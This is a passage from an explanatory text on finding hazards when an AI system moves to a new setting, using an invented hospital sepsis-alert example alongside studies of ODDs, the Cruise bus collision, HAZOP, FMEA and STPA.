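For the first row, the earlier arithmetic shows that if sensitivity and specificity stay the same, Hospital B will have fewer alerts, but a larger share of them will be false. The danger is that nurses will stop taking alerts seriously, and no calculation can show whether this will happen. The assumption column is useful here because a lower base rate could easily sound like good news.

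### Descriptions by experts and descriptions from data

Experts usually write the table's list of attributes early in a project. This works well when they understand the system and its surroundings, and it takes little more than their time. Experts can include a condition that has never occurred, such as a power cut during a network failure. They are worse at noticing things that seem too familiar to mention, and at working out how conditions affect one another.

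One remedy is to start from a hazard and work backwards. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, did this for a car that parks itself. They started from the hazard of the car failing to detect an object properly and split an accident into events: an object is present, the car detects it, the car brakes, and the two collide. They then used a fault tree, a diagram that breaks a hazard down into causes joined by "and" or "or", to find the conditions behind each event. Detection depends on weather, lighting, the angle of the sun, speed and the curve of the road. Braking depends on speed and on whether the surface is wet, snowy or covered in gravel.

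Someone thinking only about the car's camera could easily have left out the road surface. The same exercise at Hospital B would start from late treatment and follow a reading from the bedside to the record, the alert, the nurse and the doctor. But the team needs to know some hazards before it can start, so in practice it will have to return to the table after the analysis on paper.

Another option is to derive the description from records of past operation. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, treat each recorded set of conditions as a point and put a bell-shaped curve around it. The height of curve i at a new set of conditions x is αᵢ(x), which is close to 1 near the recorded point and falls towards 0 further away. They combine the N curves like this:

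α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − αₙ(x)), where n = N

If two recorded points each contribute 0.6 and the others contribute nothing, α is 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84. The new conditions count as inside the ODD if α reaches a threshold. The researchers set the threshold using records they left out when constructing the ODD, so that no more than, say, 10% of further records from the same source should fall outside. The curves are narrower around isolated points, so a single unusual record can't extend the ODD very far.

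Christensen and colleagues tried this on two experimental systems for preventing collisions between aircraft, one that steers vertically and one that steers horizontally. They already knew the correct ODD for both, so they could check the result. More than 99% of the test conditions the method accepted were inside the ODD. But at the 10% setting it accepted only 59% of the valid conditions for the vertical system and 46% for the horizontal one, because the recorded data did not cover large parts of the ODD.

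An operator who relied on this description would therefore reject many conditions the system could handle. The description is still better than the common shortcut of drawing the smallest boundary without dents or holes that encloses all the data. In one experiment, the researchers removed a region from the vertical system's data and tested whether each method would still include it. The simple boundary wrongly admitted 54.7% of test points from that region, compared with 4.2% for the new method, or 0.55% once the researchers gave it examples of what to exclude.

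A more basic limitation, which the researchers acknowledge, is that the method finds conditions that are common in the records, whether or not they are safe. If alerts at Hospital A often came too late on one ward, the conditions on that ward would still count as normal. The validation data also came from the same sources as the construction data, so nobody has shown how well the method works when the setting changes. The method can only compare recorded attributes, which may not include the time of data entry.

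When a system moves to a new hospital, such a method is probably best used to generate questions. The developer could derive a description from Hospital A's records, compare Hospital B's records with it, and show the staff the ones that fall outside it. This could reveal unusual combinations that experts would not think to list, such as a low temperature and a very fast pulse in an elderly patient. But it requires a large set of comparable records from both hospitals, which a small hospital may not have.

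### How combinations multiply

Each attribute needs categories, and narrow categories soon produce too many combinations to manage. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance divide fog into five levels, from visibility of more than 1,610 metres to less than 60 metres. They use five levels for outside light, three each for rain, snow and speed, and two for the car's lights. These six attributes alone give 1,350 combinations, and a seventh with three levels would make it 4,050. Some combinations can't occur or rarely do, but checking each of the rest is still a lot of work.

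With two levels per attribute, there are only 64 combinations. But "foggy" might then cover visibility of both 200 metres and 20 metres, and a test at 200 metres provides very little evidence about performance at 20.

Ideally, the boundary between two categories would fall where the system starts to behave differently. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance looked for such points by simulating drives and fitting a decision tree (a set of if-then rules) to the results. The rules still have to be read carefully. For the same lighting, fog and sun, one rule puts every speed above about 44 km/h outside the ODD, while the next allows speeds above about 57 km/h if the rain isn't too heavy.

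The table for the sepsis alert has the same problem on a smaller scale. Its five differences make ten pairs, which a team can discuss in one meeting. Suppose a nurse takes a worrying reading at 2 a.m., a doctor orders a blood test when the reading appears in the record, and the alert fires only once the result arrives. At Hospital A, the reading is in the record by 3 a.m. and the result arrives by 4 a.m. At Hospital B, the nurse types in the reading at 8 a.m. and the result arrives at noon, so the alert fires ten hours after the reading was taken instead of two.

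If the nurse had taken blood at 2 a.m. without waiting for a doctor, the delays would have overlapped, and the alert could have fired at 8 a.m. Neither row of the table shows this by itself, because it depends on who waits for whom. Discussing differences in pairs will still miss a hazard that needs three at once, such as a late alert that reaches a busy nurse who can't order treatment.

### What the list leaves out

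Comparing two settings won't reveal a difference in an attribute that nobody listed. The rental company whose cars got stuck on the ferry had presumably never considered that a car might move with its engine off. A longer checklist helps a little, but the same kind of people write it, with the same assumptions. It may be more useful to have a nurse from Hospital A work a few shifts at Hospital B and write down whatever surprises her. She might notice the late entry on the first evening, and the exercise would cost a few days' wages.

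A list can also include a condition without stating what the system has to do in it. In *From Operational Design Domain to Action*, Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado (2026), who work at the self-driving truck company Torc Robotics, point out that an ODD describes where an automated vehicle may operate but generally not what it must be able to do there. They therefore combine 21 behaviours on highways, on city streets and in depots with six layers of conditions: road layout, signs and rules, temporary changes, moving objects, the environment, and digital information.

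In one example, a truck has to change lanes on a slippery three-lane highway, at night and in rain, while another vehicle cuts into the target lane, leaving 1.5 seconds before a collision. The truck passes if it keeps a large enough gap, doesn't swerve too hard and settles in the middle of the new lane within three seconds. A tester could not get these details from an operational design domain (ODD) that only lists rain as a permitted condition.

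This matters when a truck leaves the highway for a depot, where it must also follow the operator's own rules and line up with a loading bay, and where the crew's signals vary between operators. Shinde and colleagues conclude that requirements written for highways don't carry over directly. They describe their list as illustrative and incomplete, and their evidence that it works is that they used it to specify their own system. They don't measure whether it uncovers more hazards than an ordinary ODD. Using the list also further multiplies the cases to consider, because each combination of conditions must be checked for each relevant behaviour.

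For the sepsis alert, a column for the required behaviour would be enough to start with. There, the hospital could restate the condition "one nurse to 12 patients at night" as a requirement it can test, such as "a nurse examines the patient within 30 minutes of an alert, even with 12 patients".

### The Cruise bus collision

On 23 March 2023, a driverless car belonging to Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, hit the back of a city bus in San Francisco. The car was moderately damaged and nobody was hurt (Claims Journal, 2023). The bus was articulated, with front and rear sections joined by a flexible connection.

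Cruise explained the collision in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), which it filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. The car detected both sections of the bus as it pulled out of a stop. When the bus moved into the car's lane, the rear section hid the front one. The software predicted that the hidden front section would keep moving and that the rear would follow. But the bus was slowing down, and the car braked too late. Cruise traced the fault to a software release of 12 January 2023, corrected it in all 300 affected vehicles two days after the collision, and said the fault had caused no other crash.

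Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University and former safety adviser to the regulator, sees the collision as a failure to adapt. The National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025) summarises her workshop remarks, in which she cited the collision as an example of a company expanding to San Francisco without enough training on articulated buses. She concluded that nobody should assume a system built for one context will work in another.

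The two accounts differ on what happened as well as on what to learn from it. In *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, an essay for IEEE Spectrum, Cummings writes that the model estimated where the back of the bus was from the dimensions of a normal bus, and that it rejected correct data from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. She attributes the claim about bus dimensions to Cruise, but the recall report mentions neither bus dimensions nor lidar. The report also dates the fault to a new software version, not to the company's arrival in a new city. Cruise had its head office in San Francisco. The essay's example of a fleet that moves to a city with different buses is hypothetical.

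This makes the collision weaker evidence about moving between cities than the workshop summary suggests. But Cruise had an interest in presenting the fault as rare and already fixed, and its report gives no information about how many articulated buses were in the training data or whether earlier versions would have braked in time. Cummings could be right about the training even if the January release introduced the fault.

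If Cruise's account is right, a simple comparison of cities would not have been enough to reveal the hazard. It would have flagged articulated buses if the old city had none, but engineers checking the software would have found that it recognised them. The failure required the car to detect both sections of the bus and then lose sight of the front one before the bus slowed down nearby. To find this hazard in advance, someone would have had to ask what the car must do when part of a vehicle disappears from view.

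Cummings's essay also argues more generally that a model becomes outdated if developers never update it, because traffic keeps changing as new kinds of scooter appear and construction zones move. A written description can become outdated too. If Hospital B's laboratory cuts its delay from four hours to one, or the night shift loses a nurse, the table will be wrong even though the software hasn't changed. Skoglund and colleagues recommend treating an ODD like other safety documents, with a record of each change, the reason for it and who approved it, and an analysis of how it affects safety. For the hospital, that means dating each row and naming someone responsible for keeping it up to date, such as the laboratory manager, who will know about a new analyser months before the alert's developer does.

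## Finding hazards by structured analysis: HAZOP, FMEA and STPA

Once a team has listed how Hospital B differs from Hospital A, it has to work out how each difference could harm a patient. Safety engineers do this on paper, using procedures that make them examine a system from a particular angle. A checklist starts from problems that others have already met. HAZOP starts from the information that flows through the system, FMEA from its parts, and STPA from the commands and feedback between people, software and equipment. These three methods overlap a good deal when applied to the sepsis alert, but each draws attention to hazards that a team using another could easily miss.

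### Who has to be in the room

These procedures organise what the participants know, so a hazard that depends on something nobody in the room knows will probably stay hidden. In *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*, Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026) describe a well-staffed example from their development of MammoBot, a two-armed robot. It holds patients with little upper-body strength in position for a breast X-ray, which staff can't do because of the radiation. A radiographer first took the team through the existing procedure in a series of workshops. Roboticists explained what the arms could and couldn't do, and a charity for people with spinal injuries described the difficulties patients might have getting into position. Radiographers, roboticists, computer scientists and legal experts then looked for hazards together.

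For the sepsis alert, a sensible minimum team would be a nurse who works nights at Hospital B, a doctor who treats sepsis there, someone from its laboratory, the person who maintains its patient records, an engineer from the developer, and a facilitator who knows the method. Most of them come from Hospital B because that is where the unknowns are. For example, the engineer knows what the software does when a blood pressure reading is missing, but would need the nurse to say how often that happens at night.

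A ward manager is a poor substitute for the nurse, because the manager may describe the written procedure instead of what people do. Stefanakos and colleagues warn that an analysis loses much of its value if the finished system departs from the design analysed, and the same is true if a ward departs from its manual. The facilitator can also help by asking the nurse to speak before the doctor, because junior staff may not want to contradict a senior colleague.

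### Checklists of AI hazards

A checklist is the easiest place to start. *AI Hazard Management*, an early one by researchers at Siemens and the Technical University of Munich, contains 24 items from the research literature. They include wrong labels in the training data, an unsuitable degree of automation, and overfitting, where a model fits its training data too closely to work well on other data. The researchers call these items AI hazards, but most of them, such as wrong labels, are causes of hazards.

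A team first shortens the list to the items that can arise at the project's current stage (planning, data collection, modelling, deployment or monitoring). Domain experts and data scientists then remove the items that don't matter for the particular use and record why.

Filtering by stage leaves out relevant hazards when a finished system moves to a new site. Hospital B is about to deploy the alert and then monitor it, and only eight of the 24 items belong to those stages. The filter excludes unrepresentative training data, for example, because the framework assigns that item to data collection, which the developer finished long ago. The developer may have checked that the data represented Hospital A's patients, but they may not represent Hospital B's. A team in this position should therefore go through all 24 items.

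Removing items that don't matter for the use can be quick and sound. For software that looks for dangerous faults in power grids, the researchers ruled out discrimination against groups of people because the software used only measurements of voltage and current. They kept data drift, a change in the inputs over time, because grids differ in size and climate, and suggested retraining the model with data from each new location. Hospital B couldn't dismiss discrimination so easily, because its readings come from nurses, who may check some patients less often than others. The grid exercise took four hours of interviews with the project's lead data scientist and domain expert. The interviews only simulated the decisions the process requires, so they give some idea of the time needed but little evidence of the benefit.

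For the sepsis alert, the most useful item is probably "operational data issues", which covers unexpected differences between test data and data in use. This item may lead a nurse from Hospital B to mention that she types in her readings at the end of the shift, while a data scientist working alone might only propose monitoring the data. No item covers an alert that nobody reads. Of the list's 24 items, 19 concern the AI software itself and five concern the wider application: the ODD, the degree of automation, transparency to users, hardware, and operational data.

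*Landscape of AI safety concerns* (Schnitzer, 2024), which has the same first author as the earlier checklist, later connected this kind of list to the safety case. The developer tries to show that each known weakness of AI is absent from the system, and uses the results as evidence. The paper applies this approach to a driverless regional train. Showing that a weakness is absent takes more work than ticking off an item, but the developer still starts with weaknesses already listed.

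### HAZOP

Engineers developed the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, in the 1960s as a structured form of brainstorming. A team picks one flow, such as liquid in a pipe or data sent to a computer, and writes down what should happen. It then combines this intention with guide words such as "no", "late" and "more". For each combination, the team looks for a believable cause, works out the consequences, and checks for existing safeguards. If the team can't think of a cause, it records that and moves on.

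At Hospital B, the team might start with the flow of vital signs into the model. The intention is that each patient's temperature, pulse and blood pressure reach the model every hour, under the right name and with the time of measurement. Four guide words are enough to show the procedure:

| Guide word | Deviation | Cause at Hospital B | Possible harm | Question to settle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No readings reach the model | The patient is away having a scan, or the nurse had no time for a round | The last score stays on the screen and looks reassuring | Does the software flag missing readings or reuse old ones? |
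| Late | Readings reach the model hours after the nurse took them | Nurses type them in at the end of the shift | The alert comes after hours of untreated illness | How old are the readings when the model uses them? |
| More | Twelve hours of readings arrive within a few minutes | A nurse enters the whole night's notes at once | The software mistakes a slow rise in pulse for a sudden one | Does it use the time of measurement or the time of typing? |
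| Other than | The readings belong to a different patient | A nurse copies them from a handwritten list after two patients have swapped beds | One patient receives needless treatment and the other receives none | Does the record warn about implausible jumps? |

The worksheet at Hospital A would also have included the word "late", but the nurses there would have answered that a reading might be an hour late on a bad day, and the team would have moved on. The same word helps the team at Hospital B identify a serious hazard because different people answer.

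Applying the guide word "More" reveals a hazard that the comparison of the two hospitals missed. If nurses enter their readings just before they go home, any alerts that depend only on those readings will arrive during the shift handover. The departing nurse may then assume her colleague will deal with the alert, while the colleague hasn't yet heard about the patient. The danger comes from the timing of the alerts rather than their number, since 1,150 a year is only about three a day across the whole hospital.

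Stefanakos and colleagues used SHARD (Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design), a version of HAZOP for computer-based systems. It has five guide words: omission, commission (doing something nobody asked for), early, late and value. They divided a MammoBot session into eight stages, from starting the robot to releasing the patient, and applied the words to each action and decision. The start-up stage mostly produced technical problems, such as wrong settings. Timing and sequence problems became more common later, when the robot, patient and radiographer had to coordinate. For example, the arms might start to move before the system had confirmed the patient's posture. The team therefore rewrote its requirements so that the arms could not move until the posture was valid and the patient was ready.

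Stefanakos and colleagues also found that some guide words add nothing in some places. If the software only checks whether a condition is true, a premature check gives a wrong or missing answer, which other guide words already cover. Skipping such combinations saves time, but a team should write down which ones it skipped, as they did.

The main drawback of HAZOP is the meeting time it takes. Suppose the sepsis alert involves six flows, including laboratory results, patient names and the message to the nurse. With five guide words for each flow, the team would have 30 combinations to discuss, which would take five hours at ten minutes each. A team could save time by starting with the flows that differ between the two hospitals. HAZOP may also miss a hazard that lies between flows. For example, the worksheet for vital signs follows the readings only as far as the model, so it doesn't cover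 what the nurse does with the alert.

### FMEA

In a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a team lists the parts of a system, the ways each part can fail, and what happens next. The method dates from military projects of the 1940s, and engineers later used it in the Apollo programme. Three rows for Hospital B could look like this:

| Item and its function | Failure mode | Cause | Effect | Existing protection |
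|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory link: delivers blood results to the model | Results stop arriving | A software update changes the format of the messages | The model calculates scores without them, and a very ill patient may get a low score | A nurse may notice that the patient looks ill |
| Model: estimates the risk of sepsis | The score is too low | The patient takes a heart drug that keeps the pulse slow | No alert | A nurse may notice that the patient looks ill |
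| Alert: brings a nurse to the bedside | A correct alert appears but nobody reads it | The nurse in charge is with another patient, away from the screen | Nobody examines the patient | A nurse may notice that the patient looks ill |

In the third row, the model, the network and the screen all worked. Whether the team finds the failure depends on how it fills in the first column. If the entry reads "Screen: displays the alert", there is nothing to record, because the screen did display it, but the failure is obvious if the entry gives the alert's purpose, which is to bring a nurse to the bedside. Hospital B can therefore get more out of FMEA by listing steps in the work, including steps that people carry out, instead of only equipment.

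The team may not think of late data entry as a failure, because a nurse who types in her readings at the end of the shift is following the hospital's rules.

FMEA also tends to make each row look safer than it is, because the team considers one failure at a time. It is reasonable to write "a nurse may notice" in any one of the three rows. But all three rely on the same nurse, who has 12 patients at night. If she is too busy to read the alert, she is probably also too busy to notice that a patient looks ill. A simple precaution is to read down the last column and ask which protections depend on the same person or device. (Most worksheets also include scores for ranking the failures.)

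### STPA: losses, hazards and control

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts with the outcomes people want to avoid and works back to their causes. Leveson and Thomas divide it into four steps. The team agrees on the losses and hazards, draws a diagram of who or what controls what, looks for commands that could be dangerous, and explains how each of those commands could come about.

The losses at Hospital B could be that a patient dies or suffers injury, that nurses lose working time, or that patient data leak. The team then writes down the hazards and links each one to a loss:

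- Late examination: a patient with signs of sepsis waits more than 30 minutes for an examination (death or injury).
- Needless treatment: a patient without sepsis receives treatment for it (injury, lost time).
- No nurse available: a patient who needs urgent care has nobody to provide it (death or injury).

Leveson and Thomas recommend listing no more than about seven to ten hazards at this level, none of which should mention a particular component. They also advise against the word "unsafe", because "the patient is in an unsafe state" doesn't specify what makes the state unsafe. Inverting a hazard gives a safety constraint, such as "a patient with signs of sepsis must be examined within 30 minutes". This constraint doesn't commit the hospital to any particular solution, or even to having an alert.

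The diagram for the second step shows commands as downward arrows and feedback as upward ones, with the highest authority at the top. Written out as a table, the one for Hospital B might contain these links:

| Who or what gives the command | To whom | Command | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital managers | Ward staff | Staffing levels; deadline for typing in observations | Monthly number of alerts |
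| Doctor | Ward nurse | Orders for tests and antibiotics | The nurse's report; the patient's record |
| Alert software | Nurse in charge | Examine this patient | Typed readings and laboratory results |
| Nurse in charge | Ward nurse | Go and examine the patient | A spoken report |
| Ward nurse | Patient | Examination and treatment | Readings; how the patient looks and feels |

To check the feedback, the team considers what information each person or program needs to do its job. The software needs the patient's present condition, but it receives only what nurses have typed in. It also receives no information about whether anyone responded to an alert. The managers see only the number of alerts, which barely changed in the earlier example when missed cases doubled. The team has found these three gaps before looking for any dangerous commands. Leveson and Thomas note that simply drawing the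 diagram can reveal such flaws.

Whether an alert is a command or just information depends on the hospital's rules. If nurses must examine the patient after every alert, the alert is a command, but if they may ignore it, it is closer to feedback. According to Leveson and Thomas, misclassifying an alert rarely affects the result much, because the team looks for missing and delayed feedback in the last step anyway. A command in the diagram doesn't imply that anyone obeys it.

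### Unsafe alerts

The third step is to find unsafe control actions, which are commands that lead to a hazard in some particular context if other conditions are bad enough. A command can be unsafe because the controller doesn't give it, gives it wrongly, gives it at the wrong time, or stops it too soon or continues it too long. For the alert to the nurse, the team might write:

| What is unsafe | Unsafe control action at Hospital B | Hazard |
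|---|---|---|
| Not given | The software gives no alert while a patient shows signs of sepsis | Late examination |
| Given wrongly | The software gives an alert for a healthy patient while the ward's only nurse is treating someone very ill | No nurse available |
| Given wrongly | The software names the wrong patient after two patients have swapped beds | Late examination; needless treatment |
| Mistimed | The software gives the alert hours after the first signs of sepsis | Late examination |
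| Mistimed | The software gives the alert while one shift is handing over to the next | Late examination |
| Stopped too soon | The software clears the alert before anyone has examined the patient | Late examination |
| Applied too long | The software keeps an old alert on the screen, where it hides a newer one | Late examination |

The context in each row matters because designers would never have included an alert that was always dangerous. The context should describe the actual conditions, not the software's estimate of them. Writing "The software gives no alert because its readings are old" would be a mistake at this stage, since it names one cause and could distract the team from others.

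The last two rows apply only to commands that continue over time, such as a message that stays on a screen and could disappear too soon. They don't apply to a single pager buzz. If the hospital used pagers, the team could treat "examine this patient" and "cancel the alert" as separate commands and consider when each might come too early or too late.

Leveson and Thomas would keep a row in the table even if a safeguard already exists, because the safeguard might not work every time. An experienced nurse might well spot sepsis without an alert, for example, but she might be on her break. STPA considers the worst case, so it produces long tables. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), which covers the most advanced AI models, also identifies several unsafe versions of each command but follows up only four of them as illustrations. A hospital would have to follow up all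 of them and repeat the exercise for other commands, such as a doctor's order for antibiotics.

Leveson and Thomas call their four categories provably complete, meaning that every unsafe alert will fit into one of them. A team may still fail to think of some of those alerts.

### Tracing a late alert to its causes

In the fourth step, the team works backwards from an unsafe control action and writes a loss scenario, an account of how it could happen. Take the alert that comes hours after the first signs of sepsis, and a patient whose readings alone would be enough to trigger it:

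1. The patient's blood pressure falls at 2 a.m., but the alert doesn't fire until 8 a.m.
2. Until then, the software calculates a reassuring score.
3. It does so because the latest reading in the record is from 7 p.m., before the night shift began.
4. The nurse measured the low blood pressure at 2 a.m. but wrote it on paper.
5. She has 12 patients, the only computer is at the nurses' station, and the hospital's rules allow her to type in her readings at the end of the shift.

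A team that stopped at the third point would record "delayed data" and might ask the developer for a faster connection, which wouldn't help because the reading is on paper. Leveson and Thomas insist that a scenario involving poor feedback is unfinished until it explains why the feedback was poor. In one of their examples, an aircraft's automatic brakes don't engage after landing because the software wrongly registers the plane as still in the air. A broken sensor could cause this error, but so could a wet runway, on which the wheels slide instead of turning.

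The fifth point concerns the managers' deadline for entering observations. The deadline was probably harmless as long as nurses and doctors told each other urgent news directly, but it became dangerous when the hospital added software that relies on the record. Nobody made a mistake that night and nothing broke, so a search for faults could easily have missed the scenario.

The team also needs scenarios in which the software gives a correct alert but nobody acts on it properly. For instance, the nurse in charge may have left the ward, or the patient may be away having a scan. A nurse may also arrive within minutes and recognise sepsis, but be unable to give antibiotics because the only doctor who can prescribe them is in surgery. The team can easily miss this last case if it assumes the process ends when the nurse reaches the bedside.

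Leveson and Thomas say that saving time by listing causes in a few words each, such as "late data" and "no doctor", essentially turns STPA into an FMEA, because the team no longer sees how causes combine. Writing full scenarios takes practice. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025), a set of training slides, proposes a more formal way of writing them, partly because beginners get stuck at this step. The fixed structure should also help reviewers notice missing scenarios.

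### What each method turned up at Hospital B

The four methods direct a team's attention to different places:

| Problem at Hospital B | Checklist | HAZOP on vital signs | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data don't represent Hospital B's patients | Yes, if the team skips the filter by stage | No | Possibly, as a cause of a low score | Possibly, as a cause of a missing alert |
| Readings are hours old | Possibly, under "operational data issues" | Yes, under "late" | Unlikely, because nurses follow the rules | Yes, as a cause of a late alert |
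| A whole night's readings arrive at once | Unlikely | Yes, under "more" | Unlikely | Possibly |
| The laboratory link fails | Unlikely | Only if the team studies that flow as well | Yes | Yes, as missing feedback |
| Nobody reads a correct alert | No | No | Yes, if the team lists people's tasks | Yes |
| Managers can't see missed cases | No | No | Unlikely | Yes, from the diagram |

This comparison can't show that STPA finds more hazards in practice, because the example is invented and anyone who already knows about the late readings can record them on almost any worksheet. The choice of method matters more when participants don't yet know what the problem is.

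The methods differ less than they appear to in the table if a team applies them broadly. A HAZOP could follow the alert all the way to the patient, and an FMEA could include a row for the managers' deadline. But someone would have to think of adding these steps, whereas drawing the STPA diagram requires the team to decide who controls the nurses.

### Adapting STPA to machine learning

A machine-learning model follows patterns that nobody wrote and few people can inspect, unlike an aircraft's brake controller, which follows rules written by engineers. In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) examined whether STPA still works for such models. They tried it on three systems: a Dutch model that warns doctors about sepsis in premature babies, a program that learns how much insulin to give people with diabetes, and image generators that artists use to plan videos. STPA's four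 steps needed only a few changes.

One change concerns the losses, because there is much less agreement about which effects of AI count as harm than there is about plane crashes. For the infant sepsis model, Rismani and colleagues listed death, injury, wasted time, damage to the doctor's reputation and breaches of privacy. For the image generators, they listed losses of creativity and diversity. They recommend consulting published lists of social harms and the people affected, since engineers are unlikely to think of all these losses by themselves.

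They also extended the analysis to the development process. For each system they drew three diagrams, which for the sepsis model covered data collection, model development and clinical use. They used the data collection diagram to identify an unsafe action: the data team could choose input variables that already reflect a doctor's suspicion of sepsis, as with the blood cultures described earlier. Nobody would find this problem by watching the ward, and a nurse at Hospital B couldn't discover it because she doesn't know which variables the model uses.

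Many of their scenarios involved people who should have been in contact but weren't. For example, developers often use data that another group collected at another time, and have no way to report problems to that group. Hospital B should look for similar gaps between itself and the developer. It should ask who tells the developer when its laboratory replaces an analyser, and who tells the night nurses when the developer retrains the model.

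Rismani and colleagues used their experience to write a guideline called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems) for people with no training in system safety. They argue that it helps organisations track new hazards as a system changes and trace each harm to someone who can prevent it. Four graduate students tried a draft, and their feedback led to clearer wording.

The study is good evidence that analysts can apply STPA to machine learning, but weaker evidence that they should prefer it, because it doesn't compare the results with those of another method. One author also did most of the analysis, and the others reviewed it. For the babies' sepsis model, the team relied mainly on a published paper and a meeting with the model's developer and a data scientist, although it did check its findings with experts. A hospital that relied on the same kinds of sources would learn a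 lot about the model but might learn nothing about how its own night shift works.

STPA itself has limits. Rismani and colleagues point out that a diagram of commands and feedback poorly describes people who decide together, as a nurse and a doctor often do at the bedside. They also found that drawing a boundary around the model alone was of limited use. Developers choose the training data and the type of model, but they don't control what the model learns.

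Others have adapted STPA for narrower purposes. *RL-STPA* (2026) reinterprets the steps for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns how to act by trial and error. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) describes a version in which a language model supports the analysts. In one of its examples, a filter that checks an AI system's answers wrongly suppresses correct ones. A safeguard is also a controller and can do harm. If Hospital B set the software to withhold any score based on readings more than two hours old, the nurses would lose the alert for most of the night. The paper therefore repeats the analysis after each change to the controls.

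### Choosing and combining methods

The arguments for checklists and FMEA are mainly practical. Many engineers already know FMEA, and a small hospital can go through a checklist in an afternoon. Both are also easy to audit. An inspector can check an FMEA against the equipment list for omissions, and can read the team's reason for each item it struck off a checklist. STPA results are also traceable, since each unsafe command is linked to a hazard and a loss, but an inspector has to know the hospital well to judge whether the diagram includes the right people. Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that STPA takes expertise and time, and that a poor analysis could give false assurance.

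The argument for STPA is that patients can come to harm even when every part works. The late readings, the alert during handover and the doctor in surgery at Hospital B are all examples. Moving a system to a new setting makes such problems more likely, because its parts have usually passed their tests but the people and routines around them are new. Stefanakos and colleagues report that many of MammoBot's hazards came from poor timing, premature actions and misunderstandings rather than broken components.

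That finding deserves some caution because the team used SHARD to look for technical and procedural problems and deliberately limited STPA to mistakes by radiographers and patients. The STPA results were therefore bound to be about people. The study shows that the two methods can complement each other, but it doesn't show what either would have found alone. MammoBot is still a prototype, so there are no accidents with real patients to compare with the predictions.

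The division of work between SHARD and STPA is still worth copying. The SHARD analysis led to rules such as a limit on how long the system may take to detect a fault. The STPA analysis separated the radiographer's mistakes from the patient's. Radiographers might trust the automation too much or approve a movement too early, whereas patients might move unexpectedly or be unable to say that something hurt. These problems need different remedies. A clearer display could help the radiographer, but a patient in pain needs an easy way to stop the robot.

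For the sepsis alert, the team could begin with the whole checklist, then apply HAZOP to the flows that differ between the hospitals and STPA to the path from the alert to the treatment. An FMEA of the network, screens and laboratory link would help the technicians who maintain them. The order isn't critical, but drawing a simple STPA diagram first helps the team decide which flows and parts to study in detail.

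A smaller change in context needs less analysis. If Hospital A installed the same alert on a second ward with the same staffing and routine for entering observations, a checklist and an hour with the ward's nurses might be enough. The full set of analyses becomes worthwhile when the users or their authority change, or when the software starts to act without waiting for a person.

Combining methods also produces duplicates. The late readings appear in the HAZOP under "late" and in the STPA as a cause of a late alert. The team should enter them once in the hazard log, which records each hazard with its causes, its remedy and the evidence that the remedy works. Here the hazard is the late examination, and entering readings at the end of the shift is one of several causes. If the log listed the two findings as separate hazards, the hospital might fix the data entry, close both items, and forget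 that a patient can still wait for hours because nobody has read the alert.

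## How many hazards structured analysis finds and misses

Suppose Hospital B has 25 separate hazards in its log after the analyses. The log can't show how many are missing, because nobody has a complete list to compare it with. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* argues that without a systematic method, nobody can be highly confident of having caught every significant risk. That seems right, but following a method doesn't guarantee that every significant risk has been caught.

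The number of hazards depends on how finely a team divides them. Late examination is a single hazard in Hospital B's log, but another hospital might list late examinations at night and during handover separately. A claim that some method finds 80% of hazards therefore means little unless we know who drew up the full list and how. People can compare an analysis with another source, such as a second team's list, an older analysis by experts, or later incidents.

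### Estimating what two teams both missed

Capture-recapture, a method for estimating the number of fish in a lake, can also estimate the number of hazards. Biologists catch some fish, mark them and release them, then catch a second batch and count how many are marked.

Suppose two teams analyse the sepsis alert separately. One finds 20 hazards, the other finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's hazards. If it was equally good at finding the ones the first team missed, its 15 hazards are about half of all there are:

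Estimated total = (first list × second list) ÷ hazards on both = 20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30

Together the teams found 25 different hazards (20 + 15 − 10), so about five remain.

With lists this short, the estimate of missed hazards is very rough. Someone has to decide whether two differently worded entries describe the same hazard. If the teams match nine entries instead of ten, the estimate rises from five to about seven, and if they match eleven, it falls to about three.

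A bigger problem is that the formula assumes the second team was as likely to find a hazard the first team missed as one it found. Some hazards are usually harder for everyone to find. Suppose there are 40 hazards, and each team has a 90% chance of finding each of 20 obvious ones and a 10% chance of finding each of 20 obscure ones. On average, each team finds 20, and about 16 appear on both lists. The formula then gives a total of about 24, which is roughly what the teams have already found together. They would conclude that they had missed one hazard at most, when they had missed about 16.

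Late data entry could easily be one of the 16. If neither team includes a nurse who works on Hospital B's wards, neither will hear about it, and the estimate will be the same as if the hazard didn't exist. When both teams have similar backgrounds, the estimate is best treated as a minimum, so even a low estimate is not a good reason to stop looking.

The estimate can also be too high. If one team studies only the equipment and the other only the nurses' work, their lists will hardly overlap, and the formula will give a very large number of missing hazards even if together they have found nearly all of them. Teams whose lists will be compared this way should use the same method on the same part of the system. A small hospital without enough people for two teams can ask two nurses to each write a list on their own before the first meeting.

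### One system, two analysts

In *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017) applied both methods to a car system that warns the driver of a likely collision and brakes if the driver doesn't respond. One researcher analysed the system with STPA. A colleague with 20 years' experience in industry, who hadn't seen the results, then applied FMEA using the same documents. STPA produced 22 hazards and FMEA 21, in about the same amount of time. The team counted 13 hazards in common and 30 distinct hazards overall.

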